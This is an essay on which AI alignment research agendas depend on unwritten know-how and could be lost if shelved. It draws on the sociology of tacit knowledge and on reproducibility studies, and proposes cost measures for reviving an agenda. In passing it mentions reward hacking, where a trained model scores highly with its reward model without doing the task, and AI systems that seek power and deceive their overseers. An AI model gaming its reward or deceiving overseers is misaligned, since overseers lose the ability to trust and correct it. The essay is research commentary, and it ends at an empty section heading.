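# Tacit and codified knowledge in AI alignment research: which agendas could be lost and which could be revived

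## The agendas compared and what it means to shelve one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested beforehand. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey of that field, counts work as AI safety if it is technical and meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world.

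Alignment researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and what kind of system will pose it, so they have split into groups that work on different things. Each group pursues a research agenda, which is a line of research with a shared problem, methods and theory of change (an account of how the research would make AI safer).

An agenda produces artefacts such as papers, forum posts, code, data, proofs and experimental protocols. It also depends on practitioners, the people who have done the research and can still do it, and who have never written down some of what they know. When an agenda loses its support, the artefacts usually survive and the practitioners find other work. Whether anyone could later resume the research depends on how much of the practitioners' knowledge the artefacts record.

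Most of this research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The model's weights, often many billions of them, are the numbers in this arithmetic that stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with every text.

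Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that behaves as intended. Much of post-training relies on a reward, which is a number that scores an output. The algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A judge is the person or model that decides which of two answers, or which side in an argument, is better.

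### Four agendas

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a trained network computes and how. They hope to use what they learn about a model's internal workings to predict what it will do in new situations and to catch it deceiving people. In one branch, researchers break the model into interacting components called circuits, describe formally what each circuit computes, and check the description by intervening on the model. In another branch, sparse coding, they rewrite the activations as combinations of a few "features" at a time, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A researcher typically runs prompts through a model, records the activations, alters or deletes some of them, and sees how the output changes. Much of the day is spent working on plots and deciding whether a pattern in them is real. The researchers usually produce a paper or long web article with code.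 Arb Research lists Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* among the outputs of 2025, along with a separate open-source release of circuit-tracing tools.

Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the four agendas. Its researchers try to make precise some ideas that a plan for aligning a very capable AI might need, such as what an agent is, what it means to optimise for something, and how an agent should make decisions. Arb Research describes a long route to safety, in which researchers would first understand agents well enough to prove what is impossible and what any aligned system must satisfy, and would then use the theory to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. The daily work resembles a mathematician's or a philosopher's. Someone proposes a definition, a colleague finds a case where it gives the wrong answer, and they try to fix it. The results are theorems and essays,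 which in 2025 ranged from Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* to Alex Altair's post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*.

Debate addresses the worry that people will one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers are betting that, in the limit, a true claim is easier to argue for compellingly than a false one, so the judge can get reliable answers from debaters nobody trusts. Experimenters test whether judges reach the right answer more often with a debate than without one, and whether the advantage lasts as the debaters grow more capable. Day to day, they choose questions, write rules and prompts, train human judges or configure model judges, and read transcripts. They publish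 protocols, accuracy figures and sometimes proofs. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, proposed a new debate protocol.

Reward modelling and post-training aim to adjust a pretrained model so that it behaves as intended, and AI companies use these methods on their products. In the standard recipe, people or other models compare pairs of outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model is then trained towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Practitioners write instructions for the people who label data, inspect the labelled data, start training runs and watch their curves, and read samples to check whether the model has learned to score highly with the reward model without doing the task. The main output is a finished model. Papers and system cards, the reports that companies publish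 alongside a model, describe part of how it was made.

Post-training may not be an agenda at all. Arb Research files it under "iterative alignment", which it calls "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and contrasts it with the very coherent circuits work at Anthropic. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), labelled it a "non-agenda" and had to impute a theory of change to it. That theory rests on several hopeful assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment is, and that training a model to do what people want will also keep it from doing what they do not want. Post-training still belongs in the comparison because it has a common problem and common methods, and because it shows what happens to know-how when companies have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.

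### How large the agendas are

In its *Methodology*, Arb Research estimates that the 2025 review covers about 70 agendas and that the field is growing by around 20% a year. The review covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025, so its figures are now a year old. Its staffing estimates, given in full-time equivalents, differ greatly between the four cases.

| Agenda | Entry in the 2025 review | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
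|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations | no figure | 10 |
| Debate | Debate | no figure | 6 |
| Reward modelling and post-training | Iterative alignment (outputs: post-training entry only) | over 500 | 16 |

The same person can appear under several entries, so adding the two interpretability rows together would count some people twice. Agent foundations and debate have no figure, but Arb Research gives estimates for related agendas. For close relatives of agent foundations, it estimates 1 to 10 people on tiling agents (the study of agents that modify themselves without losing their goals), 1 to 10 on natural abstractions and 3 on the learning-theoretic agenda. For asymptotic guarantees, which shares some of its work with debate, it estimates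 5 to 10. These figures would be consistent with communities of tens of people, perhaps fewer, for agent foundations and debate, but those sizes are inferred from the related agendas.

These estimates are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and their figure for post-training fell from over 1,000 people in the 2024 edition to over 500 a year later, even though they believed the field was growing. It is much more likely that their guess changed than that the workforce halved. The orders of magnitude are probably right, with at least hundreds of people in post-training, a hundred or more in interpretability, and far fewer in the other two.

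The noise matters less here than the review's omission of private documents and chat servers. The reviewers used only public information, and they concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. Their census therefore captures hardly any of practitioners' unwritten knowledge, although it counts artefacts well. That may be why it lists only 16 outputs for post-training, despite over 500 people working on it. The search terms may also have contributed, because they favoured papers that describe themselves as alignment or safety work.

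### Refuted, defunded, absorbed or dormant

An agenda can drop out of sight for several reasons, and they have different consequences for anyone who might want it back.

Researchers refute an agenda when they show that its central claim is false, or that its methods cannot deliver what its theory of change requires. Refutation is less common than disappointing results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and gave the topic lower priority. Arb Research lists the team's post among the critiques of sparse coding, but it also found 44 outputs on the agenda for that year, because other teams were still working on it.

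An agenda is defunded when funders stop paying for it. They may stop because the work failed, because they prefer something else, or because they have run short of money, and the researchers may continue with other support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years the main center for agent foundations research, closed its Agent Foundations team, but people elsewhere kept publishing in the area.

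Absorption is harder to see from outside because the people and methods carry on under another agenda's name. Debate could be absorbed in this way. Several of its papers already appear a second time in the 2025 review, under a broader entry on using existing models to align further models. The reviewers also split and merged many entries that year, so a name can disappear from the list simply because the entries were reorganized.

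An agenda is dormant when nobody is actively working on it but its written output survives. It may have been refuted, or it may be promising but have lost its last researchers to other jobs. Some agendas are active but unpublished, and Arb Research separately lists groups that were active in 2025 with no public output that it knew of, including Conjecture, which was working on "cognitive software". For most of the agendas that seemed silent or inactive, the reviewers checked with the people involved.

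The reviewers listed the agendas they judged inactive under the heading "Graveyard". These include half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and its JEPA programme for building models that learn to predict abstract representations of the world. They also include "science of evals", the attempt to make tests of AI systems more scientific. All four cases compared here have live entries. Some of the Graveyard entries don't fit the category neatly. Half of FAIR is more an organisational unit than an agenda. The entry for science of evals links to further work, and evaluation had grown so large that year that the reviewers gave it its own top-level section, so the agenda may have been absorbed into that larger field rather than become inactive.

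Shelving an agenda means knowingly letting it go dormant, and it becomes more dormant over time. After a year, a funder can still call the people who worked on it. After ten years, some of them will have left research, the rest will have forgotten details, and a newcomer may have only the artefacts to work from.

### The insurance argument

The case for keeping minority agendas alive resembles the case for buying insurance, and it needs each of its premises.

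It is uncertain which agenda will matter, because the agendas suit different futures. Arb Research classes both reverse engineering and debate as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems seek power and deceive their overseers from the start, while the 2024 reviewers classed post-training as a bet on the optimistic case. Nobody knows which case will turn out to be true. Today's ranking of agendas may also become outdated. In the first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one reviewer recalled that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field.

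This shows only that some agenda that looks poor now might be needed later. The next premise is that ordinary incentives will not preserve it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives partial evidence for this premise. It identifies three kinds of safety research with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives, and warns that they may progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or academics. None of the three is among the four cases here, but agent foundations is plausibly in the same position because it has no product to improve. Post-training is not, since most of the industry funds it.

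The last premise is that a shelved agenda is worth something only if people can revive it in time and with a manageable amount of effort. That effort is the researcher time needed to regain a stated capability, such as the ability to run a debate experiment whose results other researchers would trust. Calendar time may be the tighter limit. Arb Research collected dates from company leaders for fully automated AI research and development, and these ran from mid-2027 to 2035. A revival that takes four years would come too late for the earlier of those dates, whatever the budget.

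A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the agenda is needed later, *V* the value of having its capability at that point, *R* the revival cost, and *s* the probability that a revival would succeed in time. Let *k* be the cost of keeping a small group at work until then, and suppose, generously, that such a group would certainly be ready. Keeping the group is worth *pV − k*. Shelving the agenda and attempting a revival if the need arises is worth *p(sV − R)*. Keeping the group is the better choice when

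*k < p[(1 − s)V + R]*

In an invented example, an agenda has a 5% chance of being needed, would be worth 1,000 researcher-years if it were, and would take 20 researcher-years to revive. If a revival has an even chance of succeeding in time, keeping the agenda going is worth up to 26 researcher-years, which is more than the 20 needed to keep two people on it for ten years. If a revival would succeed 95 times in 100, the limit drops to 3.5 researcher-years and the funder should let the group go. The agenda is equally promising in both cases and differs only in how easily it can be restarted.

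Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that most shelved agendas should stay shelved. Researchers usually leave a line of work because it has stopped producing results, and they know the work better than any funder does. Preserving many agendas would also take many people. Three people on each of 70 agendas would come to 210 researchers, more than the highest estimate for the whole of reverse engineering, and none of them would be doing work that looks better today. Agendas also turn over, so a group preserved for ten years may end up expert in questions about systems that nobody builds any more. In the example above, cutting the chance of need from 5% to 0.5% lowers the limit from 26 researcher-years to 2.6.

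The objection defeats any policy of preserving every agenda, but preserving a particular agenda can still be justified if its defenders can show two things. First, the agenda stopped, or is about to stop, for reasons other than failure, such as a funder's change of strategy or the pull of better-paid work. This matters because a refuted agenda has a *p* close to zero. Second, restarting the agenda from its artefacts would be slow or unreliable. If the papers and code are enough for a competent newcomer, the sceptic is right to store the files and move the people to other work, even if the agenda later proves vital. The argument for paying practitioners to continue is strongest for agendas where much of the skill has never been written down.

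## What tacit and codified knowledge are

Codified knowledge is knowledge stored in a form that others can use without meeting its authors, such as a paper, a program, a dataset or a proof. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, into words, code or symbols. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) discusses his example, that people can pick a familiar face out of a million others but usually cannot explain how.

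Polanyi also held that people need tacit knowledge to use anything codified. Kimble quotes Polanyi's view in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that strictly explicit knowledge is a contradiction, because words, formulae and maps mean nothing to someone who does not already know how to read them. If Polanyi is right, nobody can judge how complete an archive is without considering who will read it.

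His slogan leaves open whether people cannot tell what they know or just have not told it. The difference matters to anyone about to shelve a research agenda, because a funder can pay researchers to write down what they could explain but have not. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, based a classification on this difference.

### Three obstacles to writing things down

Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, each with its own obstacle to being written down.

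Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear. The obstacle lies in the relations between these people, and they can remove it a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and hold in their bodies and brains. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider leaning by an angle *α* at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius *r* satisfies *r ∝ v²/α*. Humans cannot ride by applying this written rule, though a robot with fast enough reactions might.

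Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can acquire only by taking part in a community. Collins's example is the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which continues with 10 in a mathematics lesson and with "who do we appreciate?" in a cheer. Any written rule for telling the occasions apart would need further rules about how to apply it. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable requires taking part in a society. Collins believes that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that a future science of social life could prove him wrong.

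The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. Evidence that personal contact was necessary therefore does not show which kind of knowledge the contact passed on.

### The TEA laser

Collins's first evidence came from physics. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by running them at higher pressure, but an electrical discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. It announced the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" or TEA laser in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the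 laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had taken part in the transfer.

The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody moved to another laboratory for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

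Secrecy explains part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove its authors had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the visitors did not know what to ask.

Open laboratories also failed to pass on what mattered, because they did not know it themselves. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In a different case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought unimportant.

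Collins acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case. The field was so new that nobody had learned its tricks as a student, and much of the skill was visible in the hardware. He also accepted that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but the laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors. The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the early literature of a young field, written by competitors largely to claim priority, was not enough to work from. Sociologists have since taken the argument much further, even claiming that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

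### The quality factor of sapphire

The second case is the measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A material's Q indicates how long it rings when struck. Physicists who build gravitational wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q, because these add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had also tried, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

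The procedure is easy to describe. An experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, makes the crystal vibrate with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the measured Q too low, so the skill lies in preventing leaks.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks, tried 20 different suspensions and reached a Q of about 20 million. When told this, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999, and in mid-June, after another week, he and the group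 measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

By working beside Checkhov, the Glasgow physicists changed almost every part of their routine.

| | Glasgow before the visits | Checkhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Tended to accept a value after several matching runs in a morning | Made tiny changes for days before believing a value |
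| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before each run | Pumped for half as long, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement |
| Suspension | About as long as in a full-scale detector | As short as possible |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
| Grease | Apiezon, a commercial product | Lard, or grease from the experimenter's own skin |

These choices had physical reasons. A short thread is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. A rougher vacuum leaves time for more trial runs. Grease keeps the thread from sticking and slipping, but too much lets the crystal wobble, and the experimenters could not put the right amount into words. One of them judged it by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. This turned out to work only for people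 with the right skin, so the Glasgow notebooks recorded whose grease was on each thread.

Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram showing a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the diagram to be schematic. Someone whose experiment was failing could not tell which of these details to act on.

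A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian claims were correct, although they had not seen a single high-Q measurement. This conviction kept them trying through months of failure. Earlier, some Western scientists had doubted the figures or wondered whether the Russians had special crystals grown for military use.

The 20 years are a poor guide to how long such a skill takes to recover, because the Cold War kept the two communities apart for much of that time. Once the visits began, the transfer took about a year, including three weeks of joint work. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with a tungsten wire, so reinvention was also possible. However, the Glasgow group could invite Checkhov back when the first visit failed, whereas researchers who try to revive a long-dormant agenda may have nobody to invite.

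### The economists' objection

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" far too freely. According to Kimble, they distinguish knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on the second.

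In some of these cases a codebook exists, meaning an authoritative set of standards and definitions that people use to interpret messages. Members of a research group may know theirs so well that they mention it only when they disagree or someone forgets what it says. A visitor who never sees them consult a document may then conclude that the group has a skill that can't be put into words, when an old textbook would explain most of it. Cowan and colleagues argue that many studies of tacit knowledge make this mistake.

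In other cases no codebook exists because nobody has found it worth producing. People who agree about what they are doing have little reason to write rules. If they come to disagree, some authority may write the rules for them, or they may follow a guru instead. For an economist, whether to codify depends on costs and benefits. The costs can be high because someone has to develop concepts and a vocabulary before writing anything, and then keep the codebook up to date, which is hardest in a new activity whose ideas are still changing. Steinmueller (2022) notes in *Economics of knowledge codification* that innovation in codification technologies moves the boundary between what stays tacit and what people can codify.

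This is a serious objection to the argument that an agenda should be kept alive because its knowledge is tacit. If the researchers have never found it worthwhile to write their knowledge down, the threat of closure makes doing so more valuable, and a funder could pay them for a few months of writing instead of ten more years of research. If they rely on a codebook they no longer mention, somebody only has to find it and store it with the papers.

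Collins does not answer the economists in his reply to reviewers, but his position there suggests he would probably concede a good deal. He writes that there is little "cannot" about relational knowledge, and that much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. But he also insists that knowledge remains tacit until it is written down, so a learner has to meet someone who has it. Once those people have gone, it doesn't help that they could have written it down. Cost is not the only obstacle, since the laboratory that passed on the electrode equations was willing to explain its method and still gave a misleading account of what mattered.

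Collins and the economists also disagree about which part of the subject deserves attention. The economists set aside knowledge that nobody can articulate, a category in which Collins includes collective knowledge. According to *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013), Collins finds collective knowledge more theoretically interesting than relational knowledge.

Other critics doubt that a codebook can do what the economists need. Kimble cites Paul Duguid's argument that readers need some way to interpret the codebook itself, so it must either explain itself or depend on another codebook, and so on without end. Mina (2010), in *Knowledge and the Evolving Economy*, drawing on a critique by Björn Johnson and colleagues, objects that codification covers only the sender's side and neglects what the receiver has to do to understand the message. Tsoukas (2002) goes further, arguing that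 nobody can capture or convert tacit knowledge because people display it only in what they do. That seems too strong for the sapphire case. A physicist who had read the instruction "Use a short thread" would have saved some time, though they would probably still have needed Checkhov.

### Is it knowledge at all?

Collins first explains what explicit knowledge is and then defines tacit knowledge by contrast with it. The philosopher Thornton argues that this approach leads to a dilemma, because tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge. The more a theorist stresses that it can't be put into words, the less clear it is that it counts as knowledge. But a theorist who spells out what people know risks making it explicit.

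His example is the TEA laser. Collins later wrote that builders who copied existing designs gave their lasers a suitably short top lead without knowing that its inductance mattered. Thornton replies that in that case nobody had any knowledge of the lead, and the builders had just copied a feature that happened to be necessary.

Thornton also objects that Collins describes tasks when he should be describing what people know about them. Collins wrote that one aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", because a robot might use Polanyi's formula. Thornton finds it odd that a robot somewhere else could make a human cyclist's knowledge less tacit.

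Collins sets this puzzle aside. He studies knowledge as something that passes between people, and for him anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to. This looser usage suits the question of revival, which is whether newcomers could do the work again. The point about the lead still matters in practice, because an interviewer could have questioned the builders for weeks without learning about the short lead, while anyone who kept a working laser would have kept it too. Research code can contain similar settings, which make an experiment work for reasons the researchers never discovered. A copy of the code preserves these settings even when a description of the method leaves them out.

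### Secrets, difficulty and opinion

A secret is knowledge that its holder could share but chooses not to. In 2001 Collins listed concealed knowledge separately from the other kinds of knowledge passed on through personal contact, and said it was not very interesting philosophically. He later classed secrets as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider still has to get them from a person. Lynch argues that relational knowledge exposes ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. One difficulty is that a company may have written its secret down in full, so the knowledge is codified but only its staff can read it. Whether a secret is written down matters greatly for revival, because a company can release a document in an afternoon, while an unwritten secret is lost when the last person who knows it forgets it or dies.

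Whether knowledge is tacit is also separate from how hard it is to learn. A specialist may need months to follow a long proof even when every step is written down. A physicist can learn to run a thread behind an ear in a few seconds if somebody demonstrates it. Papers often leave out how difficult the work was. A person who believed that anyone could learn to cycle in a minute would fall off a few times and conclude that cycling was impossible. Collins therefore proposes that experimenters report how many runs they needed for their first success and how many they need now. Alignment researchers could report their failed training runs in the same way with almost no extra work.

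Tacit knowledge can be hard to tell from opinion. *Personal or collective knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, describes intuition as "things that we feel we know, but cannot justify", and people can have that feeling when they are wrong. The two physics cases had an independent check. The laser either worked or did not, and when Checkhov said that a change would make the measurement worse, it did. When results take years, or people disagree about what would count as a result, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a researcher is skilled or just confident. The same doubt applies to research taste, the judgment that guides researchers' choices when feedback is slow.

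### Four examples from alignment research

Collins did not write about alignment research, so the following examples are illustrations, and their classification is an inference from his definitions.

The first example is an unpublished training recipe. A company has found out which data to use, how to order the stages of post-training, and which settings prevent reward hacking. To outsiders this is relational tacit knowledge, because the company withholds it for commercial reasons. Inside the company, much of it may be codified in configuration files. But these files usually record only the settings that worked, while the settings that failed and the reasons for each choice may be known only to the staff.

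A debugging habit is also mostly relational. Suppose an engineer always reads fifty of the model's outputs before believing a suspiciously good training curve. She could write this down in one sentence, but she may think it too obvious to mention or not notice that she does it. Even then, the sentence would not fully convey how carefully to read, because, as Collins remarks about clamping the sapphire, there is no exact language for how much care a step needs. Noticing which of the fifty outputs is odd may be partly somatic, like recognising a face, because it depends on a trained eye.

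The sense that a theorem misses the point is harder to classify. Suppose a proof shows that an agent will behave safely if it is separate from its surroundings, and a colleague objects that this assumption removes the problem the theorem was meant to solve. Her knowledge was at most relational, and by stating it she has begun to codify it. Often, though, a researcher feels that a definition is wrong but can't say why. What counts as the point depends on what the community is trying to achieve, so this sense is largely collective, if it is knowledge at all. In 1974 Collins argued that even algebra rests on tacit rules, such as those for when two *x*'s mean the same thing. But his evidence came from experimenters, and he admitted that he did not know how to observe the same process among theorists. Tacit knowledge is plausibly important in theoretical work, but he did not demonstrate that it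 is.

The clearest case of collective tacit knowledge is a community's shared standard for a good explanation. Interpretability researchers might agree on when to accept an account of a circuit without having a written rule. Cowan and colleagues would expect them to write one after their first serious dispute, and a checklist would help newcomers. But the researchers would still have to agree on what satisfies each item, and their standard would shift as they saw more cases. A former member could pass on some of this years later, but one person's memory is a weak substitute for a group that applies the standard and corrects mistakes.

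None of the four examples is mainly somatic. In a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living tissue, part of the method is physical skill, as greasing the thread was in Glasgow. Alignment researchers mostly work by writing text or code, and a computer runs the same program in much the same way whoever typed it. If one researcher writes a script that deletes an activation, another can repeat the deletion by running the script, without the first one's dexterity. Reading plots and transcripts quickly still takes some somatic skill, which probably fades without practice. A newcomer could rebuild it by working through old data, if the records also identify which patterns turned out to be real. Collective knowledge is harder to rebuild alone, because the newcomer also needs people who can say when a judgment is wrong.

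## How to measure how tacit an agenda is

Sorting a group's knowledge into relational, somatic and collective parts does not show how much anyone would lose if the group broke up. A comparison of costs can. Take one stated capability, such as finding a circuit in a new model and convincing other researchers that it is real, and estimate what a competent newcomer would spend to gain it under three conditions:

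- *C₀* is the cost with neither artefacts nor practitioners.
- *Cₐ* is the cost with artefacts only.
- *Cₚ* is the cost with both.

All three are in researcher-years and include any time that practitioners spend teaching. They give three quantities:

*value of the record = C₀ − Cₐ*

*absolute loss = Cₐ − Cₚ*

*tacit share = (Cₐ − Cₚ) / Cₐ*

The value of the record is the work that the artefacts save someone who has nobody to ask. The absolute loss is the extra work that newcomers face once the practitioners have gone. The tacit share is that loss divided by the work needed when using the artefacts alone.

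Here are two invented agendas, with costs in researcher-years.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| *C₀*, neither artefacts nor practitioners | 20 | 10 |
| *Cₐ*, artefacts only | 4 | 9 |
| *Cₚ*, both | 1 | 3 |
| Value of the record | 16 | 1 |
| Absolute loss | 3 | 6 |
| Tacit share | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Agenda A is more tacit than agenda B, but B loses twice as much when its practitioners leave. A's researchers kept records that cut a 20-year job to 4 years, so its practitioners could save a newcomer at most 3 more years. B's records save almost no time. Because the more tacit agenda doesn't always lose more, a funder choosing between the two should compare how much each would lose when its practitioners leave.

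In the earlier insurance calculation, the revival cost *R* is close to *Cₚ* while former practitioners are still willing to help, and it rises to *Cₐ* when they are not. That rise increases the amount worth spending to keep a group together by *p* times the absolute loss. With a 5% chance of need, the increase is only 0.15 researcher-years for A and 0.3 for B. Practitioners are valuable mainly because they make a revival quicker and more likely to work, which raises *s*, the chance of reviving the agenda in time. If the capability would be worth 1,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example, each percentage point off *s* adds 0.5 researcher-years to the amount worth spending.

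The costs also depend on the newcomer's background, and practitioners do not always help, as in the case of the electrode equations for the TEA laser. Nobody appears to have measured all three costs for an alignment agenda, so estimates must rely on proxies.

### Replication by strangers

The closest proxy for *Cₐ* is how often people with no personal tie to the authors repeat a result, and how much effort it takes them. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) distinguishes dependent reproduction, in which outsiders use the original code and data, from independent reproduction, in which they write their own implementation. Dependent reproduction tests the whole archive, while independent reproduction mostly tests the written description.

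*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest set of independent reproduction attempts. It covers 255 papers whose methods Raff had tried to implement without looking at the authors' code. He left out papers by advisers, coworkers and close friends. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard.

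Raff's records also contain the closest thing to a comparison of *Cₐ* with *Cₚ*. He emailed authors about 50 papers, and succeeded with 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. His success rate was 46% for the papers he asked about and 68% for the rest, so he probably wrote mostly when he was stuck. A few emails may therefore have made a great difference for difficult papers. But authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep going.

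He also never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one, which suggests that post-training research may be hard to reproduce from papers. He did worse than expected with papers he classed as theory, but this is weak evidence about agent foundations, because every paper in his sample proposed an algorithm and none was pure theory.

A reproduction study with a time limit gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to reproduce a paper. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and attempted the 22 for which they could get the data and hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each and did not contact the original authors. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that came with code and data, but only 33% of those that came with data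 alone. Poor documentation of the data seemed to make reproduction less likely, but poor documentation of the code did not, provided the code was available. They list lack of time as a cause in 12 of the 22 attempts, so for many of these papers the study shows only that 40 hours was not enough.

Averages are misleading because they leave out unfinished attempts. Raff, whose longest successful attempt took four and a half years on and off, suggests borrowing survival analysis from medicine. A paper "survives" until somebody reproduces it, and a statistician estimates the chance of success after a given amount of effort, counting abandoned attempts as unfinished. The same method would suit revival, where *Cₐ* may have no upper limit.

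Replication rates can overstate or understate how tacit an agenda is. A replication may fail because the original result was wrong, not because knowledge was missing. A successful one shows that someone can repeat an old experiment, which is easier than designing the next one. Even replicators who don't know the original researchers work in the same field, use the same tools and share its standards. Ten years after an agenda has closed, there may be no such people, so current replication rates probably understate how hard it would be to revive a dormant agenda.

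Alignment researchers have published little of this kind. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) set out to independently verify one interpretability paper on how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. A replication initiative described in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lists the time and money a replication would take among its criteria for choosing papers. If its members publish the hours they actually spend, they will produce some of the first estimates of *Cₐ* for alignment. A commenter on the initiative's post suggested that AI companies may have already replicated some of this work privately, in which case part of the evidence exists but is not public.

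### How long newcomers take

The time a newcomer takes to become independent, with practitioners there to help, is close to *Cₚ*. Supervisors can observe this time without setting up a replication. It covers judgment as well as procedure, because an independent researcher also has to choose what to do next.

The time a newcomer takes to become independent mixes what people learn about the agenda with what they learn about research in general, so a group that recruits experienced engineers will look easy to join. "Independent" can mean running an experiment alone or proposing one worth running, and these may be years apart. The measure also leaves out the time others spend teaching the newcomer. An academic quoted in Collberg and Proebsting's *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (2016) had stopped sharing his group's code because its members were spending more time getting outsiders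 up to speed than on their own research.

There seem to be no published figures on time to independence for machine learning or alignment. Training programmes have data on their fellows, but because the programmes have a fixed length, the data show what fellows can do at the end, not how long they would need to become independent. A funder could learn more from a small experiment that gives similar newcomers the same task and archive, lets half of them question a practitioner, and records everyone's hours. The difference in hours between the two groups would directly estimate the absolute loss.

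### Runnable code and machine-checked proofs

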